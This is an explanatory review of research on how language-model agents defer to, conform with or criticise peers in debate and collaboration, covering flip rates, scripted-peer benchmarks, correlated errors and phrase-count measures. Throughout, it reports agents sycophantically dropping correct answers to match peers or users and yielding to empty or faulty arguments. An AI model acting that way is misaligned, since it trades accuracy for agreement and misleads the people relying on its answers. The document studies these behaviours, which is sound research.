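# Deference and critique among language-model agents in debate and collaboration

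## What counts as deference or critique between AI agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by reading messages and producing answers or actions. When developers run several agents together, each agent reads text written by the others, its peers, such as a proposed answer, a summary, or a claim that the tests pass. A peer has no authority over the agent unless the developers give that peer a role such as leader or reviewer. The agent can accept or challenge what each message says. A group whose agents make this choice badly can do worse than one agent working alone.

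Much of the research on this choice uses multi-agent debate, a procedure in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT answer separately, then repeatedly showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) specify that the prompt for each revision contains the question, the agent's own answer from the previous round and the other agents' answers from that round. After the last round, a majority vote decides the group's answer. In Du and colleagues' experiment with three agents and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion.

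In one debate, two agents calculated the number of gems in a treasure chest. The first answered 225 and the second answered 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's solution, the first recalculated and got 560, then agreed with 595 a round later. Changing from a wrong answer to a correct one after reading peers' answers is called a beneficial flip, and the reverse is a harmful flip. Wynn and colleagues found that harmful flips were frequent among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B agents. Du and colleagues had earlier noted that their agents were relatively "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. But one of the debate prompts tells the agent to use the others' opinions "as additional advice", so an agent that changes its answer is partly following instructions.

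Agents also interact through handoffs, in which one agent builds on another's output. The receiving agent may not be asked for its opinion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs and finds a common path in which one agent forms a false belief and sends it to another agent, and an action follows from it. The median run had five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom, which gives other agents some opportunity to object.

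Suppose an agent reports to a peer that a company's revenue rose 12% in 2025, from $50 million to $56 million. If the peer replies, "Great, building on that, I'll draft the summary," it accepts the claim. If it replies, "Looks reasonable, though we may want to double-check the figures," it expresses a vague reservation, which doesn't commit it to a position or give the first agent anything to fix. If it replies, "The 2025 column includes $4 million of invoices from January 2026; without them the rise is 4%," it makes a specific objection, naming a fault that somebody can check. Only this last kind of reply counts as critique here. A program that searches for cautious wording could easily count the vague reservation as well.

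### Deference, conformity, sycophancy and justified updating

Deference means accepting a peer's claim or proposal because the peer holds it, whether or not accepting it is wise. An agent that checks the ledger, finds the same 12% as its peer and then agrees has not deferred, even if its reply is identical to that of an agent that checked nothing. Deference is hard to measure largely because the reply alone may not show why an agent agreed.

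Conformity, which is easier to observe, means changing one's answer to match that of one's peers, usually a majority, for whatever reason. Solomon Asch studied it in humans in the 1950s by asking subjects to match the lengths of lines after they heard several confederates give the same wrong answer aloud. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's subjects erred on 36.8% of those trials. Its own replication found an error rate of 33%, and an earlier meta-analysis of 44 strict replications found an average of 25%.

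Sycophancy is agreeing to please the other party at the expense of accuracy. Most research on it concerns sycophancy toward users, which is hard to distinguish from justified updating, since anyone should revise an answer when given good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes judging a revision by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct, because credible evidence can be misleading and a baseless assertion can be true. Its experiments also show that yielding less is not always better. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus failed to make many revisions that the evidence warranted.

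The same problem arises when researchers test agents only with peers who are wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, borrow two terms from social psychology: independence, which means judging each peer claim on its merits, and anticonformity, which means refusing to change position. The two look identical when peers are wrong and differ only when peers are right, so they test each remedy for conformity twice, once against peers who are all wrong and once against peers who are all right.

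In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of sycophancy toward users to agents debating each other. They call an agent sycophantic when it agrees excessively with another agent, "prioritizing harmony over fulfilling its designed communication objectives". A debater does this by abandoning a correct answer to match a peer's incorrect one, and a judge, the agent that picks the winning answer in some forms of debate, does it by echoing a response that is polished or confident but mistaken.

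The word "excessively" presupposes a right amount of agreement, but neither the definition nor the measures built on it specify that amount. One measure counts how often an agent drops a correct answer during a disagreement, which requires an answer key that the agent never had. Another has GPT-5-mini rate, from 0 to 100, how far an agent echoed the others without reasoning of its own. The two measures were closely correlated in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents, so they probably capture a real habit. But neither tests whether the agent had good reason to yield, given the information it had. An agent can score badly on both if it yields to a usually reliable peer on the one occasion when that peer is wrong. A third measure, the disagreement collapse rate, takes debates that begin split, with at least one agent correct, and counts those that do not end with every agent agreeing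 on the correct answer. This includes debates in which a lone correct agent holds out to the final round.

One way to define excessive deference is to measure how much more a model shifts towards an opinion when the user holds it than when someone else does. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat a stated opinion as evidence and ask a model for the probability of an outcome three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the answers were 50%, 60% and 75%, the first ten percentage points might be a reasonable response to the opinion, and the other fifteen would depend on the user holding it. The researchers also compare each model's final probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates, which requires no answer key.

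Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, make a similar comparison for peers. An agent answers a question, then answers again after seeing nothing new, other answers as plain text, or those answers presented as the views of six named people. The difference between the plain-text and named versions estimates how much the source label (the words identifying where a text comes from) influences the agent's answer. Because six people making the same claim also repeat it six times, the experiment includes a version that repeats the claim six times without names. This comes closer to isolating deference than counting changed answers does, although the labels name people rather than other agents.

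### The critique rate

The critique rate is the share of opportunities at which an agent raises a specific objection, so it depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. For example, an agent's peers might make five proposals in a session of twenty turns, two of them with errors that the experimenter planted. If the agent objects once, correctly, to one of the planted errors, its critique rate is 5% when each turn counts as an opportunity, 20% when each proposal does, 50% when each planted error does, and 100% when the whole session counts as one opportunity.

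Published figures on deference can be hard to interpret when they count sessions rather than turns. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checks the opening sentence of each turn for deference markers, phrases such as "Building on" that signal agreement before any content, but reports the results by session. Of the sessions with a leader, about 61% contain such an opening, and fewer than 1% contain a pushback marker such as "I'm not convinced". If a session had ten turns, a 9% chance of a deferential opening at each turn would be enough to produce the 61%. A much higher chance concentrated in fewer sessions could produce the same figure.

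The amount of critique observed also depends on where one looks for it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of 140 teams included a misbehaving agent. Of the 420 other agents, 332 read that peer's message, but agents in only 9 teams posted in the team chat, for a total of 11 posts. Even if every post had been an objection, the rate would be 6% by team and 3% by agent that read the message. But some agents expressed disapproval in their final report to the user, which a count of chat posts misses. The GPT agents never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed, so it would be odd to score their silence as deference.

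Planted errors give the clearest denominator for a critique rate, because the experimenter knows what there was to find. Studies that use them also need to measure how often agents object to sound work. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents' responses to tools, not peers, and found that they treated a plausible but wrong tool result as a problem in 58.8% of trials. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. At those rates, if one result in ten were wrong, about four in five reported problems would be false. Such an agent would have a high critique rate but might be of little use to the agents it works with.

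### When deference is right

Suppose an agent answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, and a peer answers correctly 80% of the time, with errors independent of the agent's. The probability that the peer is right and the agent wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the probability that the agent is right and the peer wrong is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When they disagree, the odds are therefore 8 to 3 in favour of the peer. If the agent has no other information, it should yield every time. It will then be right 80% of the time instead of 60%, with a critique rate of zero.

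Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found something like this in teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini agents that knew which member was the expert. They distinguish epistemic deference, which is adopting the expert's view outright, from integrative compromise, which is proposing a middle position. On a task of ranking equipment for survival on the moon, the gap between team and expert performance was smaller in teams with more deferential turns (r = −0.44). The relation was stronger (r = −0.68) on a hidden profile, a group task in which the shared facts point to a wrong choice and facts held by single members point to the right one. A third task, about survival at sea, showed no clear relation. These are correlations in about thirty conversations per task, but they fit the arithmetic, since averaging an expert's answer with a worse one makes it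 less accurate.

The number of peers who disagree with an agent is harder to interpret than their quality, because the agent sees the same messages whether the peers err independently or repeat one source. Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time and three peers, each right 60% of the time, all give the opposite answer. If the four err independently, the probability that the peers are right and the agent is wrong is 0.3 × 0.6³ = 0.0648, and the probability of the reverse is 0.7 × 0.4³ = 0.0448. Given that they disagree, the peers are right with probability 0.59, so the agent should defer to them even though each is less accurate than it is. If all three repeat one source, they count as one peer. The two probabilities become 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the peers are right with probability 0.39 and the agent should keep its answer.

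The first calculation is related to the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, the theorem guarantees that a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters grows more reliable as voters join. Language models are often not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was ρ = 0.39. By the standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of voters, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a case close to the example above, in which three model calls for trading signals were each right about 60% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.96. They were worth 1.03 independent votes, and their majority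 was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if they had been independent.

These correlations are large enough to change what the agent should do. *Unanimously Bullish* models dependence by giving all voters the same chance of being right, which varies from question to question. Under that model, the three peers in the example lose their advantage once their correlation passes about 0.22. At Kohli's average of 0.39, they would be right with probability 0.46, so the agent should keep its answer.

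Discussion can make agents' judgments less independent. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to identify which component had caused a failure in their own system. Agents that first read each other's assessments tended to converge on the same component, often the wrong one, and did worse than agents that assessed the failure separately and voted in private. Agreement among three peers may therefore deserve less weight in the second round of a debate than before they have read each other's answers.

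Whether a low critique rate is a fault depends on how often an agent's peers err and how independent the agents are. An agent that objects to 5% of proposals may be catching every error if its peers err on 5% of them, but if they err on 40%, it leaves at least seven in eight errors unchallenged. Even when the rate looks right, silence is ambiguous if the agents' errors are correlated, because an agent that would have made the same mistake as its peer will usually not notice it.

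## How often do agents change their answers to match their peers?

The most direct way to measure deference is to compare an agent's answers before and after it reads its peers' answers. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. It then reads its peers' answers and changes 9 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones, so its accuracy rises to 63%. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, here 9 of 60, or 15%. The beneficial flip rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, here 12 of 40, or 30%. If the agent makes no other changes, 9 of its 21 flips, or 43%, are harmful.

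The share of flips that are harmful depends on the agent's initial accuracy. An agent with the same two flip rates but 90% initial accuracy loses 13.5 right answers per hundred questions and gains only 3. Its accuracy falls to 79.5%, and 82% of its flips are harmful, although it is no more easily misled than before. In general, if initial accuracy is a, the harmful flip rate is h and the beneficial flip rate is b, accuracy after the flips is a(1 − h) + (1 − a)b. Flips raise accuracy only if a is below b / (b + h), which is 67% in this example.

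Published figures use all of these denominators. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares a panel's labels with a reference model's and gives the share of changed labels that ended up correct, which was 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% on three datasets. *SLMJury* (2026) counts only debates that began in disagreement. When three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, incorrect peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. Yet accuracy was 87.0% after debate, compared with 87.8% for one agent. Debate stopped as soon as all three agreed, so it could not change correct answers that they shared from the start.

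### Debates between stronger and weaker models

Wynn and colleagues ran debates among groups of three agents, using every mixture of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions came from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On their own, the three models answered 75%, 57% and 42% of the CommonSenseQA questions correctly, respectively. For each group, they compared the majority vote on the agents' first answers with the majority vote after two rounds of debate.

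Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. When two Llama agents debated with one Mistral agent, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 50.2% on CommonSenseQA, from 51.8% to 43.6% on MMLU and from 82.6% to 75.8% on GSM8K. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with one Mistral agent also did worse on all three, but by at most 2.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions and five repetitions. Debate sometimes helped mixed groups, as when a group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. The evidence that a weaker minority lowers the accuracy of a stronger majority is therefore good for Llama and Mistral but weak for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral.

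Across all the debates, agents changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse, and these harmful changes made up a larger share of answers in the second round than in the first. This doesn't show that agents were easier to mislead than to correct, since agents that are mostly right have more correct answers to lose. But most groups would have done better by voting at the start, so exchanging reasons often failed to improve their answers. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

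To test whether agents were simply trying to agree, Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. They also removed the "additional advice" wording from the prompt. Harmful flips did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. One possible reason is that the payoff doesn't help an agent tell which answer is right, so an agent that treats its peers' agreement as good evidence will still follow them.

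### Experiments with scripted peers

In a live debate, what an agent reads depends on what its peers happen to answer. Researchers can control this by writing the peers' answers themselves. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, did so in BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions on which they tested eleven models. It has five protocols:

- Raw: the agent answers alone.
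- Correct Guidance: six peers give the right answer before the agent responds.
- Wrong Guidance: six peers give the same wrong answer first.
- Trust: the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the current one.
- Doubt: the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the current one.

The conformity rate is the share of questions answered correctly under Raw that the agent gets wrong under another protocol. For Correct Guidance, it is instead the share of questions answered wrongly under Raw that the agent gets right. These rates are similar to the harmful and beneficial flip rates, except that the agent doesn't see its earlier answer. The independence rate is the share of questions answered correctly under Raw that the agent answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt.

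The table gives the conformity rates, in percent, that Weng and colleagues found for the largest model in each of five series.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

The Doubt column has the highest average, at 47.2%, but it measures something closer to anticonformity than to conformity in the ordinary sense. Under Doubt, all six peers answer the final question correctly, so an agent that gets it wrong has rejected an answer that it would have given alone and that all its peers endorse. The independence rate is also hard to interpret, because an agent can lower its score either by following peers who are wrong or by rejecting peers who are right. The rate rose from 19.6% for Qwen2 7B to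 57.6% for Qwen2 72B, but the increase alone doesn't show which of these errors became less common.

Under the guidance protocols, Qwen2 7B did little more than copy its peers. It corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when its peers were right, and changed 95.3% of its right answers to wrong ones when its peers were wrong.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares harmful flips, from a right answer to a wrong one, with beneficial flips, from wrong to right, in one experiment. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw one-line answers from six simulated peers, and then answered again. When the peers were split, the harmful flip rate was 15.6% and the beneficial rate was 32.7%. The harmful rate rose by 47 percentage points, to 62.9%, when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, while the beneficial rate rose by only 19 points, to 51.5%,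 when all six gave the right answer.

Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The peers gave no reasons that could help an agent solve a question it had missed, and the questions it had missed were probably harder. But the baseline, the split condition, probably matters more. Three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. This would make harmful flips less common and beneficial ones more common in the baseline itself.

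*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, lets us check this. It used the same questions and the same four models, plus two smaller ones, but its baseline was a plain request to double-check the answer. Six named peers who were all wrong raised the harmful rate from 10.3% to 66.8%, and six who were all right raised the beneficial rate from 7.6% to 63.4%. Both increases are about 56 percentage points, so from a neutral baseline these small models were about as easy to correct as to mislead.

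The results also varied widely between models. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%. But Gemma also corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when all its peers were right, so it was hardly better at telling right peers from wrong ones. Asking the models to reflect and revise at the end reduced both harmful and beneficial changes. The share of right answers given up when all peers were wrong fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and the share of wrong answers corrected when all peers were right fell from 52.7% to 33.4%.

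Neither rate includes switches from one wrong answer to another. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models switched to it in 56.8% of the cases where their own initial answer was wrong. These switches don't affect accuracy, but they are conformity, and they turn scattered errors into a shared one that a majority vote can no longer correct.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Language models often give different answers when they try the same question twice, so agents would make some changes even without peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these changes from the effects of seeing peers' answers and reasoning. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the researchers kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each agent then reconsidered each question in three separate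 conditions. Agents changed their answers 37% of the time with no peer information, 47% of the time when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% of the time when they also saw their peers' reasoning.

The second figure is about ten percentage points higher than the first, but this difference may understate peers' influence, because seeing peers' answers may also have led some agents to keep answers they would otherwise have changed. Hao and colleagues therefore compared the conditions case by case. They count a change as strict conformity if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw its peers' answers without reasons. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.3%) changed in this way.

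This is better than a raw flip rate, but keeping an answer through one reconsideration is weak evidence that it is stable. In the extreme case where every answer had an independent 37% chance of changing each time, 37% of the answers kept the first time would change on the next attempt even without peer influence. Instability is surely concentrated in some questions, and only switches to a peer's answer count, so chance probably accounts for much less than that, though it still accounts for some of the 29.3%. The control's wording also matters. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

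Of the 960 answer changes in the paper's main experiment, 295 (31%) went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Across three models and two benchmarks, the right-to-wrong share was between 15% and 31%, and changes from wrong to right were at least as common in every case. An earlier version of the paper described 57–77% of strict conformity as harmful, and Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, mistakenly repeats this as the share of changes that went from right to wrong. In the main experiment, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong changes together make up 64% of the total, which falls within that range.

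These results also depend on which cases are counted. Agents lost 20% of their stable right answers and corrected 19% of their stable wrong ones. In about half of the wrong cases, no peer had a right answer to copy. When at least one peer was right, agents corrected 38% of their stable wrong answers.

The best predictor of a change was how many peers already agreed with the agent. Agents that no peer agreed with gave up a right answer 68% of the time, and corrected a wrong one 60% of the time if some peer had the right answer. When three of four peers agreed with them, the figures were 6% and 19%. GPT-4o seems to have responded mainly to how many peers agreed with it, with only a modest ability to tell whether the dissenters were right.

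The best way to separate peer influence from random change is to ask the same question many times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, did this in October 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose between two words to fill a gap in a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it had picked less often. The change in how often the model chose that word measures the influence of the other participants, and random variation alone should not bias this measure in either direction.

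All six models shifted towards the group. When both words were ones the model had produced unprompted, a single other participant moved its choices by 22 percentage points on average, and ten moved them by 49. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the group chose a word far in meaning from the model's favourite, the average shift was zero. Current models still conformed in this experiment, but they did so among reasonable options and almost never when the group's word substantially changed the sentence's meaning. The test used only ten sentences, and in many cases either word would have been acceptable, so it can't measure how often these models would give up a correct answer in a real debate.

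Uncertainty has a similar effect when the objection comes from a user instead of a peer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed conversations with eleven models, with and without one line of disagreement from the user. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdicts on moral questions by 25.5 percentage points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions on which it was least settled. Studies that keep only the questions on which agents disagree, as Hao and colleagues did, should therefore find much higher flip rates than agents would show in ordinary work.

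### Persuasion by reasons

Even when peers certainly caused a change, the agent may have been responding sensibly to a good argument. Hao and colleagues looked for this in cases where an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer once it saw their reasoning. Of the 487 such changes, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. The reasoning evidently persuaded agents that the answers alone had not, but these changes did not make them more accurate. Over all the disputed questions, however, agents that saw full reasoning were more accurate (45.9%) than agents that reconsidered alone (42.2%).

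The paper's best-known claim is that agents will change a correct answer in response to text that has the form of an argument but does not address the question. The researchers took 145 cases in which GPT-4o had answered correctly alone and kept its answer after a peer gave a wrong one. When they then showed it text of this kind, it adopted the wrong answer in 30% of cases. With other wordings, and other sets of cases chosen in the same way, the figure ranged from 20% to 39%. Arslan also cites this range.

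Choosing cases in which the agent had resisted a bare answer fixes the comparison figure at zero, which is too low because some of that resistance was due to chance. When Hao and colleagues ran fresh trials on the same 145 cases, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 45.5% of the time after a bare answer, 48.3% after an assertion, 50.3% after the empty argument and 72.4% after a specific but faulty argument. The error rate was only 2 percentage points higher after the empty argument than after the assertion, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +9.

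In a larger experiment with 500 cases, replacing an assertion with an empty argument lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 34.6% to 20.8%, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 73.2% to 85.8%, and barely changed Qwen3-Plus's. All three models were least accurate when given a specific faulty argument. So the content of a bad argument seems to persuade more reliably than its form. The absolute rates deserve little weight, because in nearly half of the cases the agent had not given the correct earlier answer that the prompt attributed to it.

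A flip rate doesn't show whether an agent was persuaded by an argument or gave in. Huang and Zhang found that when a user disputed answers to arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. Asking agents why they changed their answers doesn't help much. When Weng and colleagues asked models to explain answers that had changed to match the group, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260. Both models had changed their answers in all of these cases, so the difference may be mostly in how they explain themselves.

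A flip also doesn't show that the agent was influenced by the answer coming from peers. Hu and Qu found that pasting the same wrong answer into the prompt six times, with no speaker attached, produced a harmful flip rate of 66.5%, almost exactly the same as when six named peers gave the answer. Most of what looks like deference in these small models may be a response to any answer that appears in the prompt.

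### Criticism without a change of answer

Flip rates also miss most criticism. Suppose one agent finds and explains an arithmetic error in a peer's solution, while another ignores the solution, and both keep their own answers. Both have a flip rate of zero. If the peer then corrects its error, the correction is recorded as a beneficial flip, but the criticism that led to it is not recorded. An agent that raises a sound objection and then adopts the majority's answer counts as a conformist, even though the group heard the objection and could have acted on it.

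In experiments with scripted peers, an objection can't change anyone's mind. The peers in BenchForm and in the study by Qu and colleagues are prewritten text that cannot reply, and the researchers score only the option that the agent selects. This cleanly measures how far peers' answers move an agent. But the critique rate could be anything from zero to 100% for the same set of answers, and finding it requires reading what the agents wrote.

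## Which words signal deference, and how are they counted?

The simplest way to measure deference in agents' writing is to count phrases such as "I fully agree" and "I disagree". *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* does this for agents that write research proposals together. In most of its experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discuss a topic such as neuroscience or reinforcement learning, and one of them then writes a proposal with a title, a hypothesis, a method and an experiment plan. The researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every way of organising a group, and compared how varied the proposals were.

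In a leader-led group, one agent plays an experienced academic who assigns an aspect of the topic to each of two collaborators, sums up each round and writes the proposal. In a horizontal group, all three agents play first-year PhD students. The horizontal groups' proposals were more varied, with a Vendi score (an estimate of the effective number of distinct ideas in a set) of 8.1, compared with 6.9 for the leader-led groups. The researchers suspect that collaborators were agreeing with the leader instead of offering their own ideas, and the phrase counts are part of their evidence.

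### Opening phrases

The researchers code a leader-led session by comparing the opening sentence of each collaborator's turn with two lists of phrases. Deference markers include "Building on", "Following", "As you noted", "Excellent point" and "I fully agree". Pushback markers include "I disagree", "however", "alternatively", "I'm not convinced" and "correct me if I'm wrong". The earlier figures, deference in about 61% of sessions and pushback in under 1%, come from these lists. An opening also counts as deferential if it restates an earlier speaker's claim before adding to it. A phrase search can't detect such restatements, and the paper doesn't explain who or what identified them.

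In one neuroscience session, the leader asked Collaborator 1 to explore applications of neuroimaging and Collaborator 2 to focus on limitations and ethics. Collaborator 2 began, "Building on Collaborator 1's point about multimodal neuroimaging", then described what combining two kinds of brain scan had revealed about decision-making. The final proposal was about using multimodal neuroimaging to treat disorders of memory and decision-making. The marker seems to reflect real deference here, since an agent assigned to discuss limitations started by adding another success.

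But matching phrases against the lists doesn't account for what comes after the phrase. An agent that begins "However promising this already is, a second dataset would make it better" matches the pushback list without objecting to anything, and "Correct me if I'm wrong" can introduce either agreement or doubt. Matching also doesn't account for whom the agent is agreeing with. "I fully agree with Collaborator 1 that the leader's plan is too expensive" would count as deference, although the agent is objecting to the leader.

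"Building on" is particularly weak evidence of agreement. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) has separate codes for agreeing and building on in students' discussions. In one of its examples of building on, a student responds to the suggestion that everyone in the group is tall by saying that she is 5'4".

Reading only the opening sentence can also make an agent look deferential when it acknowledges another agent's view and then objects. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of language-model agents label text excerpts separately, then discuss those they had labeled differently. Like human coders, the agents acknowledged each other's views and proposed alternatives.

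The 61% is a share of sessions, and it is unclear how many turns each session had. Collaborators wrote an average of 167 words per turn and 337 per session, which implies two turns per session. But the prompts describe four rounds in which each of the two collaborators speaks once, which would make eight turns. The share of turns that opened deferentially could be anywhere from 31% to 61% if sessions had two turns, or from 8% to 61% if they had eight.

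The paper gives no marker rate for horizontal groups or any other group without a leader, so it doesn't show that having a leader makes deferential openings more common. A per-session rate would not have settled this either, because the word counts for horizontal groups imply about five turns per session. If each turn in both kinds of group had an independent 20% chance of opening deferentially, a marker would appear in 36% of two-turn sessions and 67% of five-turn sessions.

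The paper compares leader-led and horizontal groups in other ways. Leader-led collaborators stayed closer to the session's opening message, with an average text similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.44 in horizontal groups. But their turns were about as novel as the students' when measured against everything said earlier in the session.

The prompts could explain some of the difference in wording. The collaborators' instructions are to follow the leader's assignments and "build upon others' ideas", so an agent that opens with "Building on" may be echoing its prompt. The students' prompt describes them as people who ask fundamental questions and seek clarification. The paper contrasts a collaborator that begins "To build on the Leader's framing" with a student that asks how researchers check causal assumptions in practice, and both roughly follow their prompts.

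Language models also use some polite wording by default. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) examined feedback written by people and by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The models relied disproportionately on hedging and indirectness, even in positive contexts. These are older models, and they were commenting on people's performances, not on other agents' proposals. Still, a marker count needs a baseline from the same model under a similar prompt, and it needs to include more than one kind of word. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), both hedges and negations were rarer in group discussion than in solo reflection, so a drop in negative words alone is poor evidence of deference.

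### Polite consensus collapse

*Diversity Collapse* also has a stricter test, which applies to whole sessions. It calls a session a "polite consensus collapse" if it meets three criteria:

- No turn contains an explicit critique, a disagreement marker or a proposal for a different research direction from the one the leader assigned.
- No collaborator raises a research question or sub-problem that was not already in the leader's framing.
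- The title and abstract of the final proposal recombine keywords and directions from the leader's first message, without adding a new theme.

This test is more informative than the phrase lists because it is based on what agents contributed and what happened to those contributions. It can also flag sessions in which nobody uses a stock phrase. In the paper's example session on reinforcement learning, Collaborator 2 opened by describing "a fascinating tension" between two families of methods, a phrase that matches neither list.

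However, the criteria leave a lot to the reader's judgement. In that session, the leader assigned one collaborator the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and the other scaling up. The final title was "Synergistic Hierarchical and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Continuous Control", which the paper calls a direct synthesis of the leader's framing. But in the published excerpt, hierarchical and model-based methods first appear in Collaborator 2's turn, so another reader could reasonably decide that the session fails the third criterion.

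A session in which two collaborators competently fill in the details of a leader's good plan may also meet all three criteria. The test can't be used to compare leader-led groups with leaderless ones, because two of the criteria refer to the leader's framing. The paper doesn't report how many sessions collapsed by this test.

### The Constructive Conflict Ratio

To measure disagreement turn by turn, the researchers had a language model compare each message with the one before it and give it a single score from 1 to 10 for disagreement or novelty. A score of 1 to 4 means the message echoes or adds to the previous one, 5 to 6 means it supplies a minor detail, 7 to 8 means it offers a soft critique or refinement, and 9 to 10 means it is a major disruption. The Constructive Conflict Ratio at a given turn is the share of discussions in which that turn scores 7 or more. If the third message scores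 at least 7 in 15 of 50 discussions, the ratio at turn three is 30%.

The judge avoids two weaknesses of the phrase lists because it reads the whole new message and scores each turn. But putting novelty and disagreement on one scale creates errors in both directions. An agent that ignores its peer and changes the subject could score 9 without disagreeing with anyone. An agent that points out a wrong figure in its peer's table could score 5 for a minor detail, even if the proposal depends on that figure.

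The judge also sees only the last 400 characters of the previous message, which is about the final third of a 167-word turn. If an agent objects to a claim its peer made at the start of that turn, the judge sees the objection but not the claim.

The paper mainly uses the ratio to compare ways of organising a discussion, and combining novelty with disagreement can affect that comparison. In one arrangement, the agents split into random subgroups each round and see only their own subgroup's messages. The researchers found that this kept the ratio highest late in the discussion, and concluded that subgroups sustain critical engagement. But an agent's message will often seem novel next to one it never saw. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge compared only messages from the same subgroup. If the judge also compared messages across subgroups, some of the apparent conflict may be between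 agents that were unaware of each other's views.

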